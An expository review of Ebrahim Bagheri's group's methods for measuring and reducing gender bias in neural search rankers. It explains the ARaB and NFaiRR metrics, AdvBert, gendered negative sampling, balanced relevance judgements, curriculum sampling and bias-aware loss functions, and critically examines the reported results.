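# Ebrahim Bagheri's methods for restraining gender bias in neural rankers

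## What gender bias in search rankings is and how it is measured

Gender bias in search rankings is the tendency of a search system to rank documents about one gender above documents about the other when the query gives no reason to do so. For example, a search for how to become an engineer doesn't specify a gender, so if most of the top results describe men, the skew comes from the collection of documents, the ranking software, or the examples used to train that software. Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2022) worry in *Bias-aware Fair Neural Ranking for Addressing Stereotypical Gender Biases* that stereotypes in search results strengthen the same stereotypes in readers.

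Ebrahim Bagheri, a computer scientist at Toronto Metropolitan University (Ryerson University until 2022), has published on gender bias in search rankings since 2021 with a small and fairly stable group. Amin Bigdeli is first author of the papers that rewrite queries or change the training data. Shirin Seyedsalehi is first author of those that change the loss function, the model's internal representation and, most recently, the order of the training examples. Bagheri co-authored all of these papers and supervised Seyedsalehi's doctorate, with Morteza Zihayat as co-supervisor. Two theses cover much of the work: Bigdeli's *Exploration and Mitigation of Stereotypical Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) and Seyedsalehi's *Mitigating Gender Bias in Neural Retrieval Systems* (2025). The group also wrote a book-length survey, *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in Information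 Retrieval Systems* (Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2024).

### How a neural ranker learns

Most of these methods act on neural rankers, which are trained language models that score each document's relevance to a query and order the documents by score. Running such a model on millions of documents for every query would take too long, so the search has two stages. First, BM25, a standard formula that matches the words of the query against the words of each document, quickly fetches a list of candidates, often a thousand. The neural ranker then processes each candidate together with the query, scores it, and re-sorts the list. It cannot add documents that BM25 missed, so it can contribute gender bias only by moving candidates up or down.

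The ranker learns relevance from examples. The group trains on MS MARCO, a collection of about 8.8 million text passages and real questions from the Bing search engine's logs. More than 500,000 of the questions have at least one relevance judgement, a record that a given passage answers the query. Each training example combines a query, a passage judged relevant to it, and some negative examples, which are passages the ranker should learn to treat as not relevant. The negative examples usually come from BM25's top results. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, in *A Light-weight Strategy for Restraining Gender Biases in Neural Rankers* (2022), took 20 for each query from BM25's top 1,000. Nobody had judged those passages, and the procedure assumes that a passage without a judgement is a wrong answer.

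Training then adjusts the model so as to lower a number, the loss. Seyedsalehi gives a common version, the margin loss, which for one relevant passage d⁺ and one negative example d⁻ is

```
loss = max(0, m − s(q, d⁺) + s(q, d⁻))
```

where s(q, d) is the ranker's score for document d on query q, and m is the gap that the designer wants between the two scores. The full loss is an average over many such pairs. With m = 1, a relevant passage at 2.0 and a negative example at 1.4 give a loss of 0.4, and training pushes the two scores apart. Once the negative example has dropped to 1.0 or below, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect.

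This formula doesn't refer to gender, so nothing in it prevents a model from learning bias. If the relevant passages contain male words more often than the negative examples do, a model that gives male words a small bonus will have a lower loss than one that ignores them, and training will favour it. The underlying language model also brings associations from the text it learned on before it was trained to rank.

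### The findings that prompted the work

In 2020 Navid Rekabsaz and Markus Schedl ran BM25 and several neural rankers on queries that do not refer to gender. According to Seyedsalehi, every system favoured male content, and the neural rankers did so more than BM25. The effect was strongest in rankers based on BERT, a language model that represents each word based on its context. Starting from pretrained word representations tended to increase the bias.

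Bagheri's group examined relevance judgements as a possible cause of gender bias. In *Exploring Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Relevance Judgement Datasets* (2021), Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to label queries as female, male or neutral and applied it to 51,827 MS MARCO queries. It labelled 2,222 as male, 1,405 as female and the rest as neutral. They kept 1,405 queries of each kind and analysed the passages recorded as answers with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a dictionary tool that counts words by category. Answers to female queries had more words about anxiety and sadness, while answers to male queries had more about anger, achievement, power, work and leisure. The group concluded that stereotypes are prevalent in the judgements, so any ranker trained on the judgements will learn those stereotypes.

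That may be right, but the comparison does not isolate it. The classifier was correct on about 86% of queries in cross-validation, so some labels are wrong. More seriously, the female and male queries cover different topics. Seyedsalehi's sample of gendered queries includes a female query about bleeding before a period and a male query about King Philip of Spain. A medical answer will contain more words about worry, and an answer about a king will contain more words about power, regardless of anyone's prejudices.

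A later count in Seyedsalehi's thesis gives more direct evidence of a male tilt. Among 10,000 gendered MS MARCO queries, over 22% of the female ones led to mostly male documents, while only about 16% of the male ones led to mostly female documents. The people who judge relevance may contribute to this tilt. In an experiment Seyedsalehi describes, 50 crowdworkers rated male and female versions of the same documents and tended to find the version that fitted the stereotype more relevant, but the effects were small and mostly not statistically significant. With so few participants, this is weak evidence either way, though it gives some reason to look for the source of the skew in the texts first.

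The group's first attempt at a remedy changed the query rather than the judgements or the ranker. It built on pseudo-relevance feedback, an old technique that runs a search, assumes that the top results are relevant, and adds their characteristic words to the query for a second search. This can add gendered words to a neutral query. In one of Seyedsalehi's examples, it added "she", "mother" and "her" to the query "Cult Lifestyles". Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *On the Orthogonality of Bias and Utility in Ad hoc Retrieval*, made the technique take account of bias when it revises the query. On four standard test collections, they reduced bias without losing relevance, contrary to the common belief that there is a trade-off between the two. Seyedsalehi acknowledges that the method works only with non-neural search such as BM25, although it was the neural rankers that had made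 the skew worse.

### Two sets of neutral queries

Nearly all the later results rest on two sets of test queries, neither of which the group made.

Rekabsaz and Schedl built the larger query set for their 2020 study. They ran seven ranking systems over MS MARCO queries and, for each system, sorted the queries once by how far their results leaned female and once by how far they leaned male. They pooled the most skewed queries from these 14 lists to get 3,924 candidates. Three crowdworkers labelled each candidate, and the researchers dropped those on which all three disagreed. This left 3,750 queries, and the set consists of the 1,765 that had no gender reference. The set is useful for comparing rankers, but it can't be used to estimate the level of bias in ordinary searches because its queries were chosen for producing skewed results.

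Rekabsaz, Simone Kopeinik and Schedl (2021) drew the smaller set from the larger. Of the 1,765 queries, they kept 215 for which two annotators agreed that skewed results would be socially harmful, in areas such as careers, health, education and politics. Examples include how important a governor is and when babies start eating whole foods. For the baby food query, a page of results about mothers could reinforce the idea that childcare is women's work. Because the two sets overlap, good results on both are not independent evidence that a method works.

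### Three ways to put a number on the skew

Average Rank Bias, or ARaB, comes from the 2020 study. It starts from how male and how female each document is. In the Boolean version, a document's male magnitude is 1 if it contains any word from a list of male words ("he", "man", "him" and so on) and 0 otherwise, and its female magnitude works the same way. The term-frequency version adds up the logarithms of the word counts. For a query q and its first t results,

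```
RaB_t(q)  = (1/t) · Σ (male(d_i) − female(d_i)),   i = 1 … t
ARaB_t(q) = (1/t) · Σ RaB_x(q),                    x = 1 … t
```

The reported figure is the average over all queries, usually with t = 10. Positive values mean a male skew, and zero is ideal.

Suppose a ranker returns three documents, the first with only male words, the second with both male and female words, and the third with only female words. Their Boolean differences are 1, 0 and −1. The running averages after each document are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their mean gives an ARaB of 0.5. The list as a whole is balanced, but the male document counts in every running average because it comes first.

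The measure and the 1,765 queries are still in use. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (Afzali, Velae and colleagues, 2025) reports a term-frequency ARaB of 0.063 for BM25 and between 0.064 and 0.084 for four older neural rankers, so the neural rankers range from almost no more skewed than BM25 to about a third more. The paper gives ARaB as female minus male, the reverse of the original formula. This looks like a mistake, because its positive figures are for the kind of systems that leaned male in 2020.

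Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl introduced the second measure, NFaiRR, in 2021. It scores each document for neutrality without regard to which gender dominates:

```
neutrality(d) = 1 − |M/(M+F) − 1/2| − |F/(M+F) − 1/2|
```

Here M and F are the numbers of male and female words in the document. Three male words and one female word give 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. A document whose gendered words do not exceed a small threshold gets a neutrality of 1 outright. The score for the list adds up the neutralities, with less weight for lower ranks, and divides by the best total that any ordering of a background set of candidates could reach:

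```
FaiRR(q)  = Σ neutrality(d_i) / log₂(1 + i),   i = 1 … t
NFaiRR(q) = FaiRR(q) / (best possible FaiRR(q))
```

The best score is 1. In the list of three, if the middle document has equal numbers of male and female words and no document falls under the threshold, the neutralities are 0, 1 and 0, and the total is 0.63. The best ordering of these documents puts the balanced one first, for a total of 1, so NFaiRR is 0.63. Reversing the list doesn't change NFaiRR, but it changes ARaB from 0.5 to −0.5.

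Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, in *De-biasing Relevance Judgements for Fair Ranking* (2023), add a third measure from LIWC's categories of male and female references. They describe it only in words, as the difference between male and female affiliation over the top ten results. The natural way to write that is

```
gap(q) = (1/10) · Σ (male share(d_i) − female share(d_i)),   i = 1 … 10
```

where a share is the fraction of a document's words that fall in the category. A 100-word passage with three male words and one female word has a gap of 0.02. The ordinary BERT ranker in their paper scored 0.011 on the 1,765 queries, which on this reading is about one surplus gendered word in every hundred. They do not state whether they drop the sign before averaging over queries.

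ARaB averages signed differences, so opposite biases can cancel out. If a ranker answers every engineering question with passages about men and every nursing question with passages about women, each list is stereotyped, but the average ARaB is zero when there are equal numbers of both kinds of question. Both lists would still score poorly on NFaiRR.

NFaiRR counts a passage with no gendered words as perfectly neutral, so a ranker can raise its score by preferring passages that do not mention people. A list of ten such passages scores 1, and so does a list of ten passages that each give women and men equal space. The first list may be what the reader needs for a query about stress and health, but it would be odd to call it fair for a query about famous scientists. ARaB is likewise zero, meaning no bias, for passages without gendered words.

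Relying on word lists also limits these measures. A biography of Marie Curie that used only her surname and no pronouns would count as neutral. The lists are in English and sort words into male and female only. Seyedsalehi acknowledges that this leaves out non-binary identities and that implicit cues vary between cultures. The measures can also disagree on the same passage. The Boolean version of ARaB treats one with forty male words and one female word as balanced, while NFaiRR gives it a neutrality of about 0.05.

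Even the founding result depends on the measure. Neural rankers are more biased than BM25 when measured by ARaB on the 1,765 queries. But Seyedsalehi reports from the 2021 study that BM25 is the least fair system and the BERT rankers are the fairest when measured by NFaiRR on the 215-query set. Both results can be true, because a ranker may put more passages without gendered words near the top and still lean male in the other top passages. A method can therefore improve one score without improving the other, so "less biased" has no single meaning. In their 2023 paper, which uses ARaB and measures based on LIWC, Bigdeli and colleagues call both "proxy measures" and acknowledge that nobody has yet shown them to be reliable.

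### AdvBert, the method to beat

When the group turned to neural rankers, one method for reducing their bias already existed, AdvBert, which Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl had published in 2021. It uses BERT to turn the query and the document into a vector, a list of numbers. From this vector, one small network predicts relevance and another, the adversary, predicts whether gender is present in the text. Training improves the adversary's predictions while adjusting BERT to make them fail and to keep the vector useful for predicting relevance. If this works as intended, the vector keeps information about relevance and loses information about gender. Bigdeli and colleagues found two faults in this method. The first is a loss of relevance, measured by MRR@10, the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, counting only the top ten. With BERT-Mini, a small version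 of BERT, MRR@10 fell from 0.205 to 0.152 on the 215-query set, although Rekabsaz and colleagues had reported that they could keep the gain in fairness without a significant loss. The second fault is that the adversary changes the model's architecture and loss function, so the method may not work for rankers with a different loss, though Bigdeli and colleagues ran no experiment on this point.

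## Changing the training data: gendered negative examples and balanced judgements

The group's first alternative to AdvBert changed only the negative examples, keeping the model and its loss function the same. Bigdeli and colleagues took the idea from work on search relevance, where better negative examples had raised a ranker's MRR@10 by as much as 17%. If negative examples affect what a ranker learns about relevance that much, they might also affect what it learns about gender.

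### How the 2022 strategy picks negative examples

Ordinary training draws each query's 20 negative examples at random from BM25's 1,000 unjudged passages. The 2022 strategy first sorts all 1,000 by how gendered they are, using the word counts that Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, introduced for ARaB. It fills some of the 20 places from the top of the sorted list and draws the rest at random from the other passages. The sampling share sets the split:

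```
gendered negatives = share × 20
random negatives   = 20 − gendered negatives
```

The group chose a share of 0.6, which means 12 gendered and 8 random negatives. A conference poster by Bigdeli and colleagues illustrates the sorting with eight candidates, whose bias scores are 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and four zeros. With five places to fill and a share of 0.6, the method would take the three passages with the highest scores and pick two of the other five at random.

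The score is never negative, so a heavily female passage ranks as high as a heavily male one. The paper does not specify how it combines the male and female counts into this score. A passage with many words of both kinds would rank near the top if the counts are added, but near the bottom if one is subtracted from the other.

The margin loss helps explain why gendered negatives have an effect. Suppose the required gap is 1 and a crude ranker ignores the query, scoring every passage with gendered words at −1 and every other passage at 0. If the relevant passage has no gendered words, the ranker's loss is 0 against a gendered negative and 1 against any other. *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents* (Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl, 2021) classed about 79% of its MS MARCO training texts as non-gendered. At that rate, about 16 of 20 random negatives would have no gendered words, and the ranker's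 average loss would be about 0.8. If 60% of the negatives were chosen to be gendered and the rest were random, only about six of the 20 would have no gendered words, and the average loss would be about 0.3.

If the share were 1 and BM25 had found 20 gendered passages, the ranker could reach zero loss in training by avoiding gendered words, without comparing any passage with its query. Most random negatives have no gendered words, so the ranker still has to learn relevance to tell them from relevant passages.

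Bigdeli and colleagues tried shares from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Relevance fell gradually as the share rose, but the loss was statistically significant only above 0.6, so they chose 0.6.

### What happened to bias and relevance

On the MS MARCO development set, a general set of queries for comparing rankers, BERT's MRR@10 fell 2.8%, from 0.3688 to 0.3583. Of two other pretrained language models, DistilRoBERTa fell 3.4% and ELECTRA rose 0.6%. None of these changes was significant.

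Bias fell on the neutral queries. On the 1,765-query set, BERT's NFaiRR rose from 0.7764 to 0.8673, and its term-frequency ARaB fell by 24.5%, from 0.1281 to 0.0967. The other two models changed by similar amounts. In the poster's example, the query "is a supervisor considered a manager?", ordinary BERT's top three included a passage that called the supervisor "he" and described a manager as "a person who manages men", while the retrained ranker put that passage at rank 22.

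The Boolean version of ARaB improved much less. BERT's score fell by 9.6% on the 1,765 queries but barely changed on the 215-query set, from 0.0157 to 0.0156, although NFaiRR on that set rose from 0.8779 to 0.9549. This is probably because the ranker pushed down male and female passages in similar numbers, as would be expected of a strategy that ignores the direction of the bias. Readers would then see fewer gendered passages, but the remaining ones would lean male about as much as before.

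NFaiRR is a poor guide to that balance. In *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) compare two lists for the query "who is the best football player". One mixes passages about women with passages about men fairly evenly, and the other is lopsided. Both get an NFaiRR of zero because every passage refers to only one gender. Their measure instead adds up the gendered words over the whole list before comparing the genders. Its correlation with NFaiRR was only 0.34 to 0.55, so a large gain in NFaiRR may come with little change in how evenly a list represents men and women.

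The paper's second claim is that the strategy maintains relevance. Its MRR@10 figures for the neutral queries support this less well than those for the development set:

| Neural ranker | Query set | Ordinary training | Share of 0.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,765 | 0.3494 | 0.3266 | −6.5% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 1,765 | 0.3382 | 0.3152 | −6.8% |
| ELECTRA | 1,765 | 0.3265 | 0.3018 | −7.6% |
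| BERT | 215 | 0.2229 | 0.2265 | +1.6% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 215 | 0.2198 | 0.2135 | −2.9% |
| ELECTRA | 215 | 0.2296 | 0.2081 | −9.4% |

All three models lost more on the 1,765 queries than on the development set. Rekabsaz and Schedl had picked those queries for their gendered results, so the right answers probably contain gendered words more often than usual, and a ranker that avoids such words will push some right answers down.

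Bigdeli and colleagues write that the drop in bias does not significantly reduce relevance. But a real loss can fail to reach significance, particularly with few queries. When a relevant passage slips from first to second place, that query's score falls from 1 to 0.5, so the average over a small set is noisy. If the difference between two rankers on the same query has a standard deviation of 0.4, the average loss over 215 queries would have to exceed about 0.053 to be significant, which is roughly a quarter of these models' scores. With 1,765 queries the threshold would be about 0.019, and all three models lost more than that. The paper reports no p-values for those losses, so a reader can't check whether they were significant.

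### The comparison with AdvBert

The creators of AdvBert had released trained models only for two small versions of BERT, BERT-Tiny with two layers and BERT-Mini with four. Bigdeli and colleagues compared their strategy with both on the 215-query set:

| Model | Training | MRR@10 | NFaiRR | Term-frequency ARaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Mini | Ordinary | 0.2053 | 0.8742 | 0.0300 |
| BERT-Mini | AdvBert | 0.1515 | 0.9410 | 0.0081 |
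| BERT-Mini | Share of 0.6 | 0.2000 | 0.9683 | 0.0145 |
| BERT-Tiny | Ordinary | 0.1750 | 0.8688 | 0.0356 |
| BERT-Tiny | AdvBert | 0.1361 | 0.9257 | 0.0245 |
| BERT-Tiny | Share of 0.6 | 0.1497 | 0.9752 | 0.0099 |

With BERT-Mini, the sampling strategy keeps nearly all of the relevance that AdvBert loses, though AdvBert reduces ARaB more. With BERT-Tiny, the sampling strategy does better than AdvBert on every measure but still loses about 14% of the original MRR@10. The paper reports that neither method significantly reduced BERT-Tiny's relevance. However, AdvBert's loss was 22%, and since the test didn't find even that significant, it gives little assurance that the 14% loss is negligible.

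The comparison may also somewhat understate AdvBert's performance. Rekabsaz and colleagues trained 80 versions of the BERT-Mini model, with different strengths and stopping points, and reported the fairest results. They also described how to choose a version that gives up some fairness to keep relevance. Bigdeli and colleagues don't say which version they downloaded. If it was the fairest one, a more balanced version might have come closer to the results of their own method.

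### Overlap with the measures, and missing judgements

The strategy picks its negative examples using nearly the same word counts that later determine its ARaB. NFaiRR is slightly more independent because Rekabsaz and colleagues extended the list from 32 words per gender to 158, partly with first names, but it also counts words. The results show that a ranker can learn to avoid listed words, including on new queries. It is much less clear that readers would encounter fewer stereotypes, since neither the strategy nor the measures can detect stereotypes expressed without the listed words.

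Abolghasemi and colleagues reverse the gender of every gendered word in the collection, so that "he" becomes "she" and "son" becomes "daughter", and check how much the ranking changes. This test would be a useful addition because it would show whether a retrained ranker treats male and female passages alike, which counting gendered words in its results cannot do.

Another weakness is the assumption that a passage without a relevance judgement is a wrong answer. Under ordinary training, a correct but unjudged passage among the 1,000 candidates has a 2% chance of becoming a negative example. If it is one of the 12 most gendered, the 2022 strategy always selects it. Some neutral queries have gendered answers. Seyedsalehi cites "rsm meaning home care", whose relevant passage describes a medical assistance scheme for groups that include pregnant women and women with breast or cervical cancer.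 For such a training query, a second good description of the scheme could easily be among the most gendered candidates, and the ranker would be trained to treat it as wrong.

The problem should be worse for queries about one gender. Nearly every good answer to "earliest pregnancy symptoms" contains female words, and the strategy applies to all training queries, including gendered ones. Bigdeli and colleagues give no separate results for gendered queries, so their paper does not show whether results for those queries got worse.

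### Balancing the relevance judgements

Under ordinary training, searches about women got worse results than searches about men. Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues compared 1,405 male and 1,405 female queries from MS MARCO in *Addressing Gender-related Performance Disparities in Neural Rankers* (2022). A ranker built on BERT-Tiny had an MRR@10 of 0.4065 on the male queries and 0.3397 on the female ones, a gap of about 20%. The gap was 14% with MiniLM, another small language model, and 22% with BM25.

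They trace the gap to the judgements. Passages recorded as answers share more words with the query when the query is male than when it is female, so a ranker can learn the connection more easily. But BM25, which learns nothing from judgements, had the largest relative gap, so biased training can't be the whole cause. The queries themselves may be part of it. All five of the paper's sample male queries name a person, such as Tom Selleck, and a rare name is easy to match. Two of the five female samples are about pregnancy and mammograms instead. Five examples are weak evidence, but they are reason to compare queries of the same type before blaming the judgements.

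Seyedsalehi and colleagues tried two remedies. Both sort the training queries into bins by how well the words of each query match its relevant passage. Query matching keeps equal numbers of male and female queries in each bin and discards the rest. Query generation keeps them all and has a language model write new queries for existing passages to make up the shortfall. Both methods reduced the disparity significantly. With DistilRoBERTa, the scores for male and female queries became about equal while the average over all queries held steady. Query generation did better than query matching, perhaps only because it adds training data.

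In 2023 Bigdeli and colleagues also used machine-written queries to reduce bias. They trained a language model to write one query for each MS MARCO passage, then labelled the queries with their 2021 classifier. This gave 460,776 male queries, 298,389 female queries and about 8 million neutral ones. They described each passage by 22 LIWC scores for emotion, thinking, drives and personal concerns, and paired each gendered query with the query about the other gender whose passage had the most similar scores. The ranker thus gets extra male and female queries whose answers are similar in emotional tone and subject matter.

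They mixed these pairs into the original training data in increasing amounts. Without them, BERT had an MRR@10 of 0.3080 on the development set. It scored 0.3100 at a ratio of 5% and 0.3002 at 25%, a loss of 2.5%. At 35% the loss reached 5.7% and became significant, so they chose 25%. At that ratio, term-frequency ARaB fell by 18% on the 1,765 queries and by 34% on the 215. The LIWC gap between male and female words fell less, by 6% and 17% respectively.

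The paper compares the balanced data only with the original data. A run with the same number of machine-written queries, paired at random, would have shown whether the LIWC matching reduced the bias or any extra synthetic data would have. The mechanism is also indirect, since the matched queries are all about men or women, while the ARaB results are for neutral queries.

These results also show how unstable ARaB can be. Ordinary BERT-Tiny has a term-frequency ARaB of 0.0356 on the 215 queries in the 2022 paper, but only about 0.005 on the same queries in the 2023 paper. AdvBert lowers the first figure by 31% and raises the second by 86%. The group had retrained AdvBert for the later comparison, so some difference is natural. But when a signed average is this close to zero, even a small absolute change is a large percentage, so the 79% reduction that the 2023 paper reports for its own method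 on the same model deserves little weight.

### Neutral examples first

Seyedsalehi's thesis keeps the original queries and judgements and changes the order of training. This method, which also appears in *Bias-Aware Curriculum Sampling For Fair Ranking* (Seyedsalehi, Le and colleagues, 2025), scores the relevant passage in each training example for gender bias and makes neutral ones more likely to come early. The sampling weight for an example with bias x is proportional to

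```
exp(−x² / 2σ²)
```

where σ controls how quickly the weight falls. With σ = 1, an example with a bias of 1 has about 61% of the weight of a neutral one, and an example with a bias of 2 has about 14%. Every example comes up eventually.

The 2022 strategy uses the negative examples to train the ranker to treat gendered words as a sign of a wrong answer. The curriculum instead starts with neutral passages, on the theory that a ranker that first learns relevance from them will be less likely to use gendered words as a shortcut when they appear later.

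With BERT-Mini on the 215-query set, the curriculum reached an MRR@10 of 0.1989 and a term-frequency ARaB of 0.0376, compared with 0.1823 and 0.0938 for the 2022 strategy. On the 1,765 queries, the curriculum reached 0.2671 and 0.0062, compared with 0.2558 and 0.0764. NFaiRR was much closer on the larger set, at 0.8382 for the curriculum and 0.8204 for the 2022 strategy. The curriculum's top results were therefore probably only a little less gendered, but much more balanced between male and female passages.

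The tables have no row for ordinary training, so they don't show how the reordering affected relevance, although Seyedsalehi describes relevance as comparable. The scores for the rival methods also call for caution, because AdvBert on BERT-Mini has an MRR@10 of 0.1753 on the 215 queries here and 0.0431 in the preceding chapter of the thesis.

Seyedsalehi also tested the reverse order, from the most biased examples to the least. This also made the results fairer than shuffled training did, but it reduced relevance by up to 7%. Since the reverse order helped too, learning from neutral passages first probably does not fully explain the fairness gains. Training on neutral examples alone also improved fairness but reduced relevance by up to 10%, which is a reason to keep the biased examples.

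The curriculum still depends on a list of gendered words, with the same overlap between training and evaluation as before. In *Self-Paced Fair Ranking with Loss as a Proxy for Bias* (2026), Le, Seyedsalehi and colleagues remove that dependence by ordering the examples by the ranker's loss, lowest first, so training needs no gender labels. This assumes that high-loss examples tend to be the biased ones, though loss can also be high because the question is obscure or the judgement is wrong.

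## Adding a penalty for bias to the loss function

The sampling strategy and the curriculum change which passages a ranker trains on, or in what order. In *Bias-aware Fair Neural Ranking for Addressing Stereotypical Gender Biases*, Seyedsalehi and colleagues left the passages alone and changed the loss. They add a bias score, which they calculate from a passage's words, to the ranker's own score for the negative example:

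```
loss = max(0, m − s(q, d⁺) + s(q, d⁻) + bias(d⁻))
```

Apart from the bias penalty, the loss is the ordinary margin loss. Suppose the margin m is 1, the relevant passage scores 2.0 and the negative example scores 0.8. The ordinary loss is zero because the scores are already 1.2 apart, so the ranker learns nothing more from this pair. If the negative example has a bias score of 0.5, the loss is 0.3, and training continues until the scores are 1.5 apart. In effect, the penalty widens the margin for each gendered negative example by its bias score.

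The bias score is calculated by counting words in the passage, so it stays constant while the model changes. As long as a pair's loss is above zero, training pushes the two relevance scores apart equally hard whether the bias score is 0.1 or 2. The bias score only affects how long the loss stays above zero. A lemma in Seyedsalehi's thesis states that the push gets stronger as the negative example gets more biased, but the proof is valid only if the bias score varies with the model's parameters, which it doesn't.

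The 2022 paper also leaves the size of the penalty unclear. The group names three possible bias scores (the Boolean and term-frequency counts behind ARaB, and a score from LIWC) but doesn't say which it trained with. The scores have different scales, and this version of the loss has no weight to adjust for that.

### Why the first version spared relevant passages

The group also considered penalising relevant passages that are gendered, but decided against it for two reasons. The penalty would push correct answers down the ranking, and an unbiased result is no use to the reader if it is irrelevant. MS MARCO also has only about 1.06 relevant passages per query, so penalising a query's only relevant passage might keep the ranker from learning what relevance is.

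The formula they rejected would have had the opposite effect to the one they feared. It subtracts the bias score from the relevant passage's score, which increases the loss. If the relevant passage in the example above had a bias score of 0.5 and the negative example had none, the loss would rise from zero to 0.3, and training would push the gendered passage even higher. A penalty on relevant passages has to be added to their score, as the group did in a later version.

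Seyedsalehi and colleagues also argue that the penalty does not affect relevant passages because it applies only to negative examples. This claim is too strong because, as with the sampling strategy, a ranker that learns to avoid gendered words will also give lower scores to relevant passages that contain them.

### Results with five language models

The group tested the new loss on five pretrained language models. The table gives the change in MRR@10 and the term-frequency ARaB before and after:

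| Model | MRR@10, 215 queries | ARaB, 215 queries | MRR@10, 1,765 queries | ARaB, 1,765 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | +2.1% | 0.022 → 0.020 | +0.9% | 0.078 → 0.072 |
| BERT-Mini | −7.4% | 0.006 → 0.005 | −4.1% | 0.065 → 0.065 |
| BERT-Tiny | +9.8% | −0.031 → −0.023 | +2.7% | 0.072 → 0.073 |
| DistilRoBERTa | −2.2% | 0.030 → 0.016 | −3.9% | 0.086 → 0.074 |
| ELECTRA | +2.0% | −0.009 → 0.005 | −0.5% | 0.072 → 0.067 |

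The penalty did little harm to relevance. The largest changes, for BERT-Mini and BERT-Tiny on the 215-query set, were less than 0.02 in MRR@10, too small to distinguish from chance with so few queries. The paper has no significance tests.

The group's conclusion that bias fell consistently on both query sets and all measures is nearly true. Bias rose in three of the paper's 60 comparisons, counting both the top ten and the top 20 results. The LIWC gap rose by 2.6% for DistilRoBERTa on the 215 queries, and ARaB rose by about 0.3% for BERT-Tiny and 0.2% for BERT-Mini on the 1,765 queries.

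A more serious problem is that most of the reductions are small. On the 1,765 queries, ARaB fell by an average of 5.5% across the five models and the LIWC gap by 5.8%. The larger percentages for ARaB on the 215 queries again come mainly from starting values close to zero. BERT-Mini's 22% reduction, for example, is a change from 0.006 to 0.005. ELECTRA went from a slight female skew to a slight male one, which counts as a 46% reduction because the group measures the change in distance from zero. This measure is reasonable, but it hides the change of direction. The direction of the starting skew also varies between papers, as ordinary BERT-Tiny leans female here but leaned male in the sampling paper.

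The small reductions make sense if only about one in five negative examples contains gendered words for the loss to penalise, as in Rekabsaz and colleagues' training texts.

The comparison with AdvBert covers only the 215-query set. AdvBert lost 19% to 25% of MRR, depending on the model and cutoff, so the new loss clearly did better on relevance. AdvBert usually reduced bias more, as the group acknowledges. It cut term-frequency ARaB by 75% with BERT-Mini and 72% with BERT-Tiny, while the new loss cut it by 22% and 27%.

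AdvBert reduced the LIWC gap by more than the paper reports. The printed reductions, 28% for BERT-Mini and 25% for BERT-Tiny, match a comparison with the group's own method instead of the ordinary ranker. Compared with the ordinary ranker, AdvBert cut the gap from 0.654 to 0.426 (35%) for BERT-Mini and from 0.664 to 0.467 (30%) for BERT-Tiny. The new loss function cut it by 9% and 7%, but it also reduced relevance less. The experiment doesn't show which method would remove more bias for the same drop in relevance.

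### Penalties and rewards for both kinds of passage

In *A Regularization Framework for Gender Bias Mitigation in Dense Neural Rankers*, Seyedsalehi, Zihayat and Bagheri tested the choice that the 2022 paper had made by argument. The article is in the journal *Machine Learning*, and Seyedsalehi's website dates it to 2025. The new loss first squeezes both relevance scores into the range from −1 to 1 with a function called tanh. It then compares the gap between them with a margin that depends on both passages:

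```
penalty: margin = m − w · bias(d⁺) + w · bias(d⁻)
reward:  margin = m + w · neutrality(d⁺) − w · neutrality(d⁻)
loss     = max(0, margin − tanh s(q, d⁺) + tanh s(q, d⁻))
```

Here w is the penalty weight, and neutrality is the document score that NFaiRR adds up. The group applied the penalty or the reward to relevant passages only, to negative examples only, or to both, which makes six variants.

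A penalty on a relevant passage makes training stop raising its score sooner. Suppose the squeezed scores are 0.6 for a relevant passage and −0.1 for a negative example. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.3, and training would raise the relevant passage's score further. If that passage has a bias score of 0.5 and w is 1, the margin drops to 0.5 and the loss to zero. The ranker still learns that the passage is relevant, but training requires a smaller gap between the two scores than it would for a neutral passage.

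Seyedsalehi and colleagues describe penalties and rewards as "asymmetric interventions" that lead training to different solutions. But the formulas suggest that the two would differ at most in the base margin if bias were exactly 1 minus neutrality. Rewarding both kinds of passage would then produce the same margin as penalising both. Rewarding only relevant passages would be the same as penalising them with a base margin of m + w, and rewarding only negative examples would be the same as penalising them with m − w.

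The last variant, with m and w both set to 1, should hurt relevance. The margin for a neutral negative example is then zero, so the ranker only has to avoid scoring that example above the right answer. Most passages are neutral, so most of the training on relevance becomes much less demanding.

The group trained rankers on BERT-Mini and a small version of ELECTRA, and averaged the results over five runs. Each cell gives the change in MRR@10, then the change in term-frequency ARaB:

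| Variant | BERT-Mini, 215 queries | BERT-Mini, 1,765 queries | ELECTRA, 215 queries | ELECTRA, 1,765 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, negative examples | −3.5%, −15.0% | −7.7%, −30.3% | −9.4%, −68.7% | −18.1%, −84.9% |
| Penalty, relevant passages | +10.7%, −59.5% | +1.1%, −64.5% | +13.4%, −75.8% | +3.4%, −71.6% |
| Penalty, both | +8.8%, −46.3% | −3.7%, −37.2% | +10.2%, −77.9% | −3.9%, −95.1% |
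| Reward, negative examples | −16.0%, −96.6% | −28.2%, −80.1% | −14.9%, −71.6% | −12.4%, −68.3% |
| Reward, relevant passages | −5.4%, −85.6% | −12.6%, −86.2% | −18.4%, −96.6% | −25.6%, −62.1% |
| Reward, both | +10.8%, −47.8% | −2.5%, −38.4% | −4.5%, −135.6% | −6.5%, −87.4% |

Penalising relevant passages for bias was the only variant that raised MRR@10 in all four tests, and it reduced ARaB by at least 59% each time. The 2022 design, which penalised only negative examples, lowered MRR@10 in all four.

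With BERT-Mini, rewarding both kinds of passage had almost the same effect as penalising both, as expected from the algebra. Rewarding negative examples greatly reduced relevance, also as expected. The −135.6% figure means that ELECTRA's skew reversed direction and became about a third as large.

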